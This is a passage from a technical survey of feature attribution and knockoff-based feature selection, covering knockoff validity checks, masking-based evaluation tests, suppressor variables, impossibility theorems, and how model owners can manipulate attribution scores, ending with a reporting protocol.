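In Mason and Fei's simulations with 128 features, ten of them relevant, MALD and the standard forest score both had high power when computed from forests, but the FDR sometimes exceeded the target of 0.2. Computing MALD from neural networks gave a steadier FDR and nearly the same power.

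*DiffKnock* (Ge and Lu, 2025) compares two scores computed from the same network. The network's first layer combines each feature with its knockoff using a pair of learned weights. The filter score compares those two weights, scaled by how strongly the feature's signal passes through the rest of the network. The gradient score compares how steeply the prediction error changes with the feature to how steeply it changes with the knockoff.

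Neither score was better in every simulation. Ge and Lu simulated 50 genes, five of them relevant. For a label built from a polynomial, the filter score outperformed the gradient score, reaching a power of nearly 0.8 at high signal strengths. For a label that mixed linear, squared, exponential and S-shaped terms, the gradient score identified nearly all the relevant genes once the signal was strong enough, while the filter score identified about half.

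They also applied both scores to 570 mouse immune cells to find genes that respond to a bacterial toxin. With 50 candidate genes, the filter score selected *Ccl3*, a known inflammation gene, in 92% of 100 repetitions, and the gradient score selected it in 87%. With 500 candidates, the filter score selected the gene it chose most often in 35% of repetitions, and the gradient score selected no gene in more than 3%.

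Zou and Tian (2026), in *GRIP2*, keep the idea of an integral but leave the feature values alone. They train a network with the penalty

s × Σ ‖wⱼ‖ᵃ

where wⱼ holds the first-layer weights that connect feature j to the network. A larger s pushes all these weights toward zero. A smaller a makes correlated features compete, so that one keeps its weights and the others lose theirs. A feature's score is the average size of wⱼ over a wide range of both settings:

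score of feature j = average of ‖wⱼ‖ over log s and a

Training a separate network for every combination of settings would take too long, so GRIP2 changes the settings at random every 25 or 50 updates during a single training run and records the weights before each change. Its score is the volume under a surface, much as the swap integral is the area under a curve, and it is higher for features whose influence persists. GRIP2 never evaluates the network on an unrealistic input, but it requires special training, whereas the swap integral works with any classifier trained on both sets of columns.

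Zou and Tian tested GRIP2 on 20,000 simulated cases with 500 features. Every fifth feature was relevant, and each relevant feature had a correlation of 0.8 with its irrelevant neighbours. GRIP2 had the highest power of the methods they compared. They then looked for mutations that make HIV resistant to each of seven drugs, with a target error rate of 0.05, and counted a selected mutation as false if it was missing from an established list. They repeated the procedure 50 times for each drug and measured stability as the average overlap between two runs, where 1 means identical selections.

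| Score | Power | Share of false selections | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIP2 | 0.222 | 0.043 | 0.53 |
| Lasso, order of entry | 0.191 | 0.037 | 0.51 |
| SHAP (based on Shapley values) | 0.070 | 0.029 | 0.73 |
| MALD | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.96 |
| DeepPINK (pairs of weights) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.00 |

GRIP2's lead over the Lasso is about as large as its statistical uncertainty, and for the drug lopinavir the Lasso had more than twice the power. The last two scores were highly stable only because they nearly always selected nothing. If Zou and Tian used the rule with the added 1, a target of 0.05 required at least twenty selections, which would explain why weaker scores so often selected nothing. Two runs of GRIP2 on the same data shared only about half of their combined selections, so a single list like the one from the UK Biobank may change considerably with a new draw of knockoffs.

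None of these three comparisons includes the swap integral. Thanasutives and colleagues used it again in their work on physical equations, but only with a linear model.

Gimenez and Zou addressed another limitation: a score for the whole dataset can hide differences between groups of cases. For example, a gene may matter only in people who carry a certain variant of another gene. Their method draws knockoffs once for the full dataset, then keeps the cases whose original features and knockoffs both lie near a chosen point. It computes scores and a threshold from those cases alone. Choosing cases by their original features only would treat the originals and knockoffs differently and invalidate the FDR guarantee. In simulations with 200 genetic features and a different set of relevant ones in each of four regions, the method kept the FDR at the target of 0.2 within every region. Selecting features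 from the whole dataset instead produced far too many that were irrelevant within individual regions.

### Finding out whether the knockoffs are valid

All these guarantees require valid knockoffs, but with real data nobody knows the true distribution of the features. Blain, Thirion and colleagues (2024) give an example with 500 cases and 500 features in *When Knockoffs fail*. The W values of irrelevant features were almost perfectly symmetric around zero when the knockoffs were based on the true covariances, but shifted toward positive values when the covariances were estimated from the data.

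This can show up in the number of negative W values. Suppose 30 of 284 features are relevant. Then about half of the other 254, or 127 give or take 16, should have negative W values. A much smaller number suggests either that many more features are relevant or that the knockoffs are invalid. This check is rough, and it works less well for scores based on accuracy, because many irrelevant features may have a W of exactly zero.

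Blain and colleagues propose a more direct test:

1. Put the real rows and the knockoff rows in one table, and label each row as real or knockoff.
2. Train a classifier on part of the table to tell them apart.
3. Measure its accuracy on the rest, and repeat with several random splits.

If the classifier does clearly better than chance, the knockoffs are invalid. Knockoffs drawn from a single Gaussian would fail this test on data with distinct groups. But passing it doesn't prove that knockoffs are valid. Suppose we give each person the waist and BMI of another person drawn at random. The knockoff rows are perfectly realistic, but a person's knockoff waist has no correlation with their own BMI, whereas a valid knockoff waist would have a correlation of 0.9 with it.

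DiffKnock generates each knockoff row from fresh noise with a diffusion model, without using the row's original values, and then adjusts each column to match the original column's distribution. Ge and Lu bound how far the FDR can exceed its target, but the bound depends on what happens when all features are swapped with their knockoffs at once. Knockoff rows completely unrelated to the original rows pass that check and fail only when some features are swapped and others aren't. Ge and Lu estimate the discrepancy by comparing single columns, whose distributions their adjustment has already matched.

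A stricter version of the classifier test uses all 2d columns. It exchanges one feature with its knockoff in a random half of the rows, then trains a classifier to recognise the exchanged rows. In the example above, the classifier would succeed easily, because exchanging waist alone removes the correlation between the two original columns. Ge and Lu recommend checks of this kind as routine, and repeating the test with different sets of features makes it more thorough.

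When knockoffs fail, a more flexible model of the features may help. Blain and colleagues apply conditional permutation to every column and state a theorem that the results become valid knockoffs as the predictions of each feature from the others improve. The theorem can't be true in general, because the new columns can be too weakly correlated with each other, as the waist and BMI example showed. But the method brought the FDR back under control in their simulations, so the W values of irrelevant features can apparently be close enough to symmetric to control the FDR even when the knockoffs are not exactly valid.

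Results from one dataset may not carry over to another. In Mason and Fei's simulations with 128 features, one of the most reliable methods generated knockoffs with a random forest and a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces synthetic data and another is trained to detect it. They also applied this method to real DNA measurements from 5,562 mouse samples, with 739 features and synthetic labels that depended on 25 of them. For linear labels, the FDR was consistently above the target, but a version that used the forest with a Gaussian model of the prediction errors kept the FDR below the target.

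The choice of score affects only power when the knockoffs are valid, but it can also affect the error rate when they are approximate. Zou and Tian compared several scores using the same approximate knockoffs on smartphone sensor data with synthetic labels. GRIP2 kept the FDR at or below every target, while DeepPINK and the Lasso often exceeded the target.

The most useful check before trusting a selection is to repeat the whole procedure on the real features with synthetic labels, using the same knockoff generator, classifier and score. The analyst picks some features at random to be relevant, generates labels from them, runs the filter and counts the false selections. Repeating this many times gives an estimate of the FDR for the dataset, though it depends on how closely the synthetic labels resemble the real ones. With swap integrals, each repetition requires retraining the classifier and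 measuring its accuracy along 2d paths.

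## Testing whether one direction or route is better than another

To compare directions or routes, analysts usually remove the features with the highest scores and measure how far the classifier's output falls. They test the scores on the classifier itself because they know which features are relevant only when the labels are synthetic.

### Masking the top-scored features

The deletion test works as follows:

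1. Rank the features of one input by score.
2. Replace the top feature with a masking value, such as black for a pixel, and run the classifier.
3. Mask the next feature too, and continue until none of the original values are left.
4. Average the outputs. A lower average is better, because it means the output fell early.

Suppose the output starts at 0.9 and drops to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 as three features are replaced one at a time. The average of the four outputs is 0.375. If the scores had ranked the most influential feature last, the outputs might have been 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, with an average of 0.625. The test uses only the order of the scores, so it cannot detect scores that are in the right order but far too large or small.

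The insertion test starts from a fully masked input and restores the top features first, so a higher average output is better. Work on text often uses comprehensiveness, the fall in output after removing only the top few words.

All these tests need a masking value, which brings back the problem of choosing a replacement. Masked inputs also lie off the data manifold, so the output may fall only because the classifier has never seen similar inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that they could think of no empirical test that would show whether a bad result came from the altered data, a flawed model or a flawed attribution method, so they turned to axioms.

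### The mask can pick the winner

The choice of mask affects which scores do best even with linear models, where they thought strange inputs were less of a concern. Suppose the output is 3x₁ + x₂ and the input is (1, 5). Masking with zero lowers the output by 3 for x₁ and by 5 for x₂, so the best ranking puts x₂ first, as IG does with a replacement of zero. If masking instead lowers each value by one unit, the output falls by 3 and 1, and the best ranking puts x₁ first, as the slopes do. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) argues that, for linear models in general, masking with zero favours IG and masking with added noise favours scores based on the slope alone.

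Schut and colleagues measured the effect on about 1,000 photographs with a ResNet50 network. They computed IG with five replacement images and used the same five images as masks in the deletion test, where a lower score is better.

| IG's replacement | Black mask | White mask | Average colour | Noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.031 | 0.080 | 0.114 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| White | 0.089 | 0.028 | 0.103 | 0.056 | 0.131 |
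| Average colour | 0.077 | 0.057 | 0.060 | 0.045 | 0.092 |
| Noise | 0.050 | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.009 | 0.076 |
| Blur | 0.057 | 0.043 | 0.068 | 0.039 | 0.071 |

Under four of the five masks, the replacement that matches the mask ranks first or ties for first. Researchers who use black as both the mask and the replacement will therefore conclude that black is a good replacement.

The choice of mask can also change which route scores better. Schut and colleagues' method, MMBS, moves pixels in randomly ordered groups, while IG moves them all together. With a black replacement, MMBS scores better than IG under the black mask (0.011 against 0.031, where lower is better) but worse under the white mask (0.183 against 0.080).

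Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 attribution methods with 11 masks. The deletion rankings changed greatly from mask to mask, while the insertion rankings stayed fairly stable. That stability is not reassuring, because about 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data. They measured this distance by comparing the network's internal activations for each masked image with those for the nearest training image. Insertion starts with a fully masked image, so a method can score well by quickly restoring whatever brings the activations close to those for training images.

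### Attempts to fix the mask

Picard and colleagues also found a trade-off among the usual masks, in that masks that removed more information made the images stranger. A generator that fills the gap with realistic content can put the same information back. If a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, the generator will replace the masked snow with more snow, and the network's output will hardly fall. Picard and colleagues propose generating an image for each network that brings the activations in the network's second-to-last layer close to zero. This improved the trade-off but did not remove it.

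Another option is to average over several masks, as *Learn to Rank* (2026) does with black, the mean colour and blur. An average depends less on any one mask, but it hides reversals like the one between IG and MMBS. Under the stricter condition in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a masking test is valid only if the model saw masked inputs during training, which few existing classifiers did.

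Another test, ROAR (remove and retrain), masks the top-scored features in both the training and test data, trains a new model and compares its accuracy with that of a model trained on randomly masked data. Because the new model was trained on masked data, a larger fall in accuracy is better evidence that the masked features carried information than it would be without retraining.

But retraining changes the question from what the original model uses to what any model could learn without the removed features. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes a model that uses only one of two highly correlated features. A correct method gives that feature all the credit, but it fails the test because a model retrained without the feature uses the other one and stays accurate. In photographs, the masked area may also have the shape of the object, and a new network can learn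 to recognise that shape.

### Do rankings of routes carry over?

Schut and colleagues also ran the deletion test on three networks, using the average colour as the mask for the two that classify photographs. They tested two versions of Guided IG, which moves the pixels with the smallest slopes first. One is the published algorithm, and the other is a slightly different version from a software library. "Smoothed" means they averaged the scores over 25 noisy copies of the input.

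| Method | Small network, clothing | ResNet50, photographs | Vision transformer, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.216 | 0.060 | 0.118 |
| Guided IG, published | 0.341 | 0.102 | 0.071 |
| Guided IG, library | 0.207 | 0.044 | 0.106 |
| IG, smoothed | 0.093 | 0.033 | 0.075 |
| Guided IG, published, smoothed | 0.161 | 0.032 | 0.024 |

The published version of Guided IG performs worse than IG on the first two networks and better on the third, while the library version performs better on all three. With smoothing, the two routes perform almost equally on ResNet50. One route's advantage over another may therefore hold for only one network, or depend on a default setting in the software.

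Rankings also change with the metric. When Martino and Tschiatschek masked images by blurring, Blur-IG did best among the earlier methods on insertion and deletion. They suspect this is partly because Blur-IG's path also blurs the image. Their own method, FRInGe, usually did best on Magnitude Aligned Scoring.

Methods can get nearly the same test results while giving different explanations. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) compared the plain gradient, IG and a related method, DeepLIFT, on neural networks that plan delivery routes. When the top-scored stop was changed, the share of decisions that flipped differed by at most 0.02 between methods, but the methods highlighted different kinds of features.

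Changing a feature directly and recording the effect gives a more specific test. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) did this with 116 features inside a language model. For a linear classifier, where IG and SHAP agree, the scores weakly predicted the size of a feature's effect on the output (correlation 0.256) but did not predict its direction (−0.054). The classifier's own weights predicted direction much better (0.410).

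In the first table, IG from random noise ranks first or second under every mask, with one tie. This fits Kavak and Wachinger's finding that using straight lines from several noise replacements usually works better than using several routes from one replacement. The evidence that any particular curved route is better is weaker.

### Planted features

Some tests avoid masks by using data in which the important feature is known in advance. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes images of handwritten digits with a small patch in the top left corner whose brightness encodes the digit. A network trained on these images was over 99% accurate, and removing the patch from the test images confirmed that the network relied on it. Expected gradients highlighted the patch. An edge detector, which ignores the network, outlined the digit, and most people would consider that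 the better explanation.

Checking that the network uses the patch is essential, because a low score for the patch would be correct if the network had learned the digits' shapes instead. Sarpong and Commey describe the same procedure for text, which is to insert a known shortcut word, verify that the trained model relies on it, and see whether the method ranks it near the top.

Planting a feature tests whether a method can find one strong, isolated cue. Real features are often weaker, correlated and interact with each other, so passing this test is a minimum requirement. Simulating labels on real features, as in the power experiments with knockoffs, preserves the correlations but still requires assuming how the label depends on the features.

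The test's designer also has to decide what counts as the right answer. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) uses a simulation with known causal effects and finds that its own method, which takes the causal structure as an input, matches those effects best. Plain IG was not designed to measure causal effects in the world, so a poor match with them doesn't show that it misdescribes the model.

### Features that only cancel noise

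Suppressor variables make this problem concrete. A suppressor has no association with the label by itself but helps the model remove noise from another feature. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a minimal example. Let the label Y be 1 or −1, let x₂ be noise independent of Y, and let

x₁ = Y − x₂

The model x₁ + x₂ recovers the label Y perfectly. If Y = 1 and x₂ = 3, then x₁ = −2. With (0, 0) as the replacement, IG gives x₁ a score of −2 and x₂ a score of 3, so the larger score goes to x₂, which carries no information about the label on its own.

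Age can be a suppressor when a model predicts a disease that affects blood pressure but is unrelated to age. Blood pressure also rises with age, so a good model uses age to estimate the patient's normal blood pressure. Suppressors can have large weights. If x₁ is the label plus noise with variance 0.8, x₂ is pure noise with variance 0.5, and the two noises have a correlation of 0.8, the best linear classifier gives x₂ a weight about as large as that of x₁, with the opposite sign.

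Haufe and colleagues list IG, Shapley values, permutation importance and the deletion test itself among the methods that assign importance to suppressors. In the example, masking x₂ with zero changes the output from 1 to −2, so a method gets a better deletion score for ranking x₂ first.

Whether this is an error depends on the definition of relevance. Haufe and colleagues want a nonzero score to imply that the feature is associated with the label by itself. x₂ is relevant under the conditional definition that Gimenez and colleagues use, because it changes what x₁ reveals about the label, so a knockoff filter that selects x₂ has made a true discovery. Haufe and colleagues' criterion would also exclude both coins in the earlier example, where the label depends on whether exactly one shows heads. *GECOBench* (2024), which tests explanations of text classifiers, acknowledges that its criterion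 of single-feature association misses such interactions. *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues that measuring importance one feature at a time is insufficient.

The distinction matters when someone acts on the score, because the model may use age only to remove its effect from blood pressure. A large score for age therefore doesn't mean that older patients get higher predictions. In the two-feature example, the output is statistically independent of x₂. Checking whether each top-scored feature is associated with the label on its own helps to spot possible suppressors, but it can't distinguish them from interacting features like the coins.

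In images, a watermark over an object can act as a suppressor. *Feature salience* (2026) argues more broadly that conspicuous structure, such as watermarks and sharp edges, affects importance scores more than information about the label does.

### Questions that complete and linear scores cannot answer

Sometimes the user has a local question, such as whether raising this applicant's income slightly would increase the predicted chance of approval, or whether the output responds at all to small changes in a watermark. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that scores with completeness and linearity, including those from IG and SHAP, can do no better than guessing at such questions.

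Two models each have a single feature, x, with an input value of 1 and a replacement value of 0. The first model outputs x. The second model's output rises from 0 to 2 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls to 1 at x = 1. Completeness requires x to have a score of 1 in both models, because both outputs rise by 1 overall. But increasing x slightly from 1 raises the first output and lowers the second.

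The general theorem rests on two assumptions:

- The feature can take a continuous range of values around the input, and at least some of the replacement values lie outside the neighbourhood that the question is about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include any behaviour of interest inside the neighbourhood, combined with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Reasonably large ReLU networks meet this condition.

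Suppose a user looks only at the scores and decides whether the output is rising or falling. Let sensitivity be the chance of correctly answering "rising" for the worst-case rising model, and specificity the chance of correctly answering "falling" for the worst-case falling model. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip already reaches this limit, with 0.5 for each. The result covers local questions about the model's output, but not the swap integral, which is not complete, or whether a feature carries information about the label.

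The theorem concerns worst cases, so trained networks might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues also average over a simple family of models, ax² − x and its higher-power versions, where a comes from a standard Gaussian. They conclude that at x = 1 the score has the wrong sign for at least a quarter of the models. The printed conditions omit one that the result needs. For ax² − x, the result holds if the replacements average zero and have a variance between 0.5 and 1, and the score then has the wrong sign for about 30% of models. A single replacement at 0.8 also meets the printed conditions but gives the wrong sign for only 2% of models, because a replacement close to the input makes the score a better guide to local behaviour.

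They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets (five tabular and three of images). For 20 inputs per dataset, they moved one feature by up to 10% of its range in each direction and checked whether the scores had predicted the effect. IG and SHAP were close to chance on almost every dataset. Plain gradients and LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs near the input, did much better on some tabular datasets, but every method was near chance on images. IG used only 20 steps, so numerical error may explain part of its result.

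Schut and colleagues reply that MMBS is also complete and linear (on average over its random draws), yet it had the best average deletion scores on all three of their networks. Both findings can be true, because deletion changes many pixels by a large amount rather than one pixel by a small amount.

The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend is to ask the classifier directly. To find out whether the output ever changes by at least ε as a feature moves up to δ from its value, run the classifier at n random positions in that range. If the output can change by at most L per unit of movement, the chance of detecting such a change is at least

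1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs give a 92% chance. The number of runs needed rises steeply when features can move together. For ten pixels of a watermark, it takes about 20,000 runs to get a chance above 90%. For a single feature, the direct test is to plot the output against the path position without adding anything up.

### Changing the scores but not the predictions

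A model's owner can exploit the same gap between behaviour near real data and behaviour elsewhere. Suppose x₂ is always an exact copy of x₁, and a lender's model outputs x₁. The lender changes it to

x₁ + c(x₁ − x₂)

The added term is zero for every real applicant, so it doesn't change their predictions. At the input (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the replacement, IG gives x₁ a score of 1 + c and x₂ a score of −c. With c = −1, all the credit moves from x₁ to x₂. If the law forbids using x₁ and x₂ looks harmless, the new scores hide the model's use of x₁.

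Slack and colleagues demonstrated an attack of this kind on LIME and SHAP in 2020. Sarpong and Commey explain that both methods query the model with unrealistic inputs, so a model can discriminate against real applicants but show no bias on those queries. Anders and colleagues showed, also in 2020, that gradient-based explanations have the same weakness.

Keeping the route on the data manifold does not solve this for IG, because the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is already on it. As in the earlier example with copied features, each slope measures how the output changes when moving off the manifold, where the lender controls the output. One fix is to use only the slope along the manifold. Here the two features can only rise together, and the output then rises at the same rate whatever c is. Splitting that slope equally gives each feature 0.5.

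Another fix is to use only the model's outputs at realistic inputs, not its slopes. If the model takes only the original columns and the knockoffs are valid, this manipulation cannot change the accuracy lost at λ = 1, because the altered model gives the same predictions there. It can still change the area up to λ = 10, since most of that area comes from inputs unlike real data.

Neither fix lets the auditor determine whether the formula contains x₁ or x₂, and both rely on a model of the manifold, whose errors leave room for new manipulation. Accidents of training can shift the scores in the same way a dishonest lender could, so the problem also affects people who train their own classifier to select features.

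### A protocol for comparing paths

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions. The steps below combine it with the checks that the evidence above supports.

1. Write down the question. If it concerns a small change to one feature, run the classifier at the changed values and skip the scores. If it concerns information about the label, decide whether a suppressor should count as relevant.
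2. Fix the classifier, the output (probability, logit or accuracy) and what counts as one feature. Individual pixels and groups of pixels can give different rankings.
3. Choose at least three replacements with different weaknesses. For a table, these could be the column average, a shuffled column and a knockoff. For photographs, they could be the average colour, random noise and real images.
4. Choose at least two routes, such as the straight line and random groups, and combine each with every replacement. Three replacements and two routes give six sets of scores. If features move one at a time, the route cannot change an IG score, so compare two upper limits or two ways of measuring distance instead.
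5. Increase the number of steps until the individual scores settle, as well as checking completeness where it applies.
6. Report the rank correlation between every pair of sets, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse. Repeat the calculation with new random draws and a retrained classifier. If switching routes changes the ranking no more than retraining does, the data give no reason to prefer either route.
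7. If a masking test is part of the comparison, use several masks, include one that matches none of the replacements, and print the whole grid with a random ranking as a control. The order of the five IG versions under Schut and colleagues' black mask has a rank correlation of about −0.5 with their order under the white mask, which an average would hide.
8. Plant a feature with a known effect, confirm that the classifier uses it, and check where each method ranks it.
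9. Plot the output or accuracy against λ, and below it the distance from the data at the same positions. A simple measure is the distance to the nearest training case, divided by the typical distance for new real cases. A boundary crossing where this ratio is near 1 is better evidence about real data than one where it is 10.
10. State every choice: the replacements, routes, upper limit, number of steps, masks, random seeds and any smoothing or clipping of the scores. Include the combinations that gave unwelcome results.
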